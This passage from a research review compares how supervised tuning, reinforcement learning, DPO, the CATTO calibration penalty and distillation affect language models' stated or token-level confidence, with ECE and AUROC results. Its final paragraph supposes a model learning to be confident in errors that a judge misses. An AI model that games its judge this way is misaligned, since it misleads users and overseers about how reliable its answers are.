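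Researchers agree more about the effect of correctness-only training, which leaves models overconfident. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, it lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372, but only because accuracy rose. Average confidence also rose, and AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the same overconfidence in token probabilities. They trained Qwen3 models to pick an option or to judge whether a text was safe, and measured confidence as the probability of the final decision token. For the 8B model on CommonsenseQA, supervised tuning gave 81.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.060, while correctness-only reinforcement learning gave 83.8% and 0.148. The reinforcement-trained model's average confidence was above 98%.

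Their explanation is that the decision token only copies a conclusion the reasoning has already reached. The token has a probability near 100% in almost every sample, so reinforcement learning has no better-calibrated samples to reinforce. They therefore adjust the token's probability directly, which lowers ECE by up to 9 percentage points at about the same accuracy. Supervised tuning kept its lower ECE on question sets outside its training data. But the main comparison reports only accuracy and ECE, so it doesn't show which method is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

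Supervised training can improve a model's calibration while making its confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on calibrated confidence statements, its AUROC on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate confidence then offset this loss. Across five such methods, starting from the supervised model gave lower ECE and higher AUROC than skipping the supervised step.

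### A calibration term inside preference training

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add calibration to DPO itself instead of repairing the model afterwards, as Xiao and colleagues did. CATTO adds a penalty for each token to the usual DPO loss:

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c,

where c is the probability of the model's favourite token and z is an estimate of whether that token is right. The estimate comes from how far the correct token's probability exceeds that of its strongest rival. For rejected answers, the penalty uses 1 − z instead. With z held fixed, this penalty is a straight line in c, so it favours 0% or 100% over an honest value in between. As with DCPO, its success has to be judged by results.

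The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on labelled classification and multiple-choice questions, and used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 to build the preference pairs. The table shows their results averaged over five question sets. The last column shows accuracy when the model produces eight answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after training on other questions | Accuracy of most confident of eight |
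|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 68.2% | 0.251 | 0.258 | 69.1% |
| Then DPO | 70.0% | 0.250 | 0.279 | 66.5% |
| Then DPO with CATTO | 70.5% | 0.212 | 0.222 | 76.2% |

The first two rows directly compare a model just before and after preference training, which is rare. DPO left average ECE unchanged on familiar questions and raised it slightly on unfamiliar ones, so it worsened calibration much less than many comparisons of base and chat models suggest.

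The last column is better evidence about ranking, because rescaling confidence without changing its order can't change which of eight candidates comes first. DPO made the model's ordinary answers more accurate but its most confident candidates less accurate, so its confidence apparently became a worse guide to choosing among answers. CATTO more than reversed this decline. The test is limited because each version of the model produced its own candidates, and because choosing among answers to one question differs from separating easy questions from hard ones. Parikh and colleagues don't report AUROC. The preference pairs came from labelled questions, so the experiment tests DPO's effect without the influence of human preferences.

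CATTO's calibration gain carried over to new question sets, though an ECE of 0.222 is still poor. The model's accuracy on those sets averaged only 32%.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can also become more or less useful as it reasons. Li and colleagues, whose comparison of three training methods appeared near the start of this reference, measured confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities concentrated on a few options. None of the methods rewarded confidence directly. The table shows averages across four mathematics tests. The AUROC column shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve, and the last column uses only the most confident tenth of finished attempts.

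| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The distilled model showed the opposite pattern to the reinforcement-trained model. Its confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but later it could be higher on wrong attempts than on right ones.

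Supervised tuning worked best for stopping bad attempts early. On AIME 2024, abandoning low-confidence attempts to cut token use to 30% raised average accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. For the reinforcement-trained model, confidence became informative only after the reasoning had settled into one approach. Using only the confidence from after that point raised the accuracy of a filtered vote to 63.5%.

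An AUROC computed from confidence at one point in a model's output can't establish that training destroyed information. Yaldiz and colleagues read confidence at the final decision token, where a reinforcement-trained model is nearly always certain. Li and colleagues averaged confidence over the whole reasoning and could use the average to pick better answers. The same caution applies to confidence stated as a number, which the model may give before or after reasoning about the question.

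### Answers that no program can check

Nearly all of these results concern a single number, a short answer, a proof-style problem with a known result, or executable code. Ordinary chatbot replies contain many claims of different certainty. *Rewarding Doubt* takes a small step toward such replies with QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several right answers, by having the model give a confidence for each item in its list. Training on these questions lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. A model trained only on single-answer questions from TriviaQA ranked the items almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.662, but its ECE was 0.178.

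Unlike lists, free text has no answer key. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could judge each answer instead. A proper score would then train the model to report its chance of satisfying the judge. If an assertive tone makes the judge miss mistakes, as it did for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, the model would learn to be confident in the errors that the judge misses. Parikh and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work, partly because the correctness of a long answer may not break down into the correctness of its tokens.
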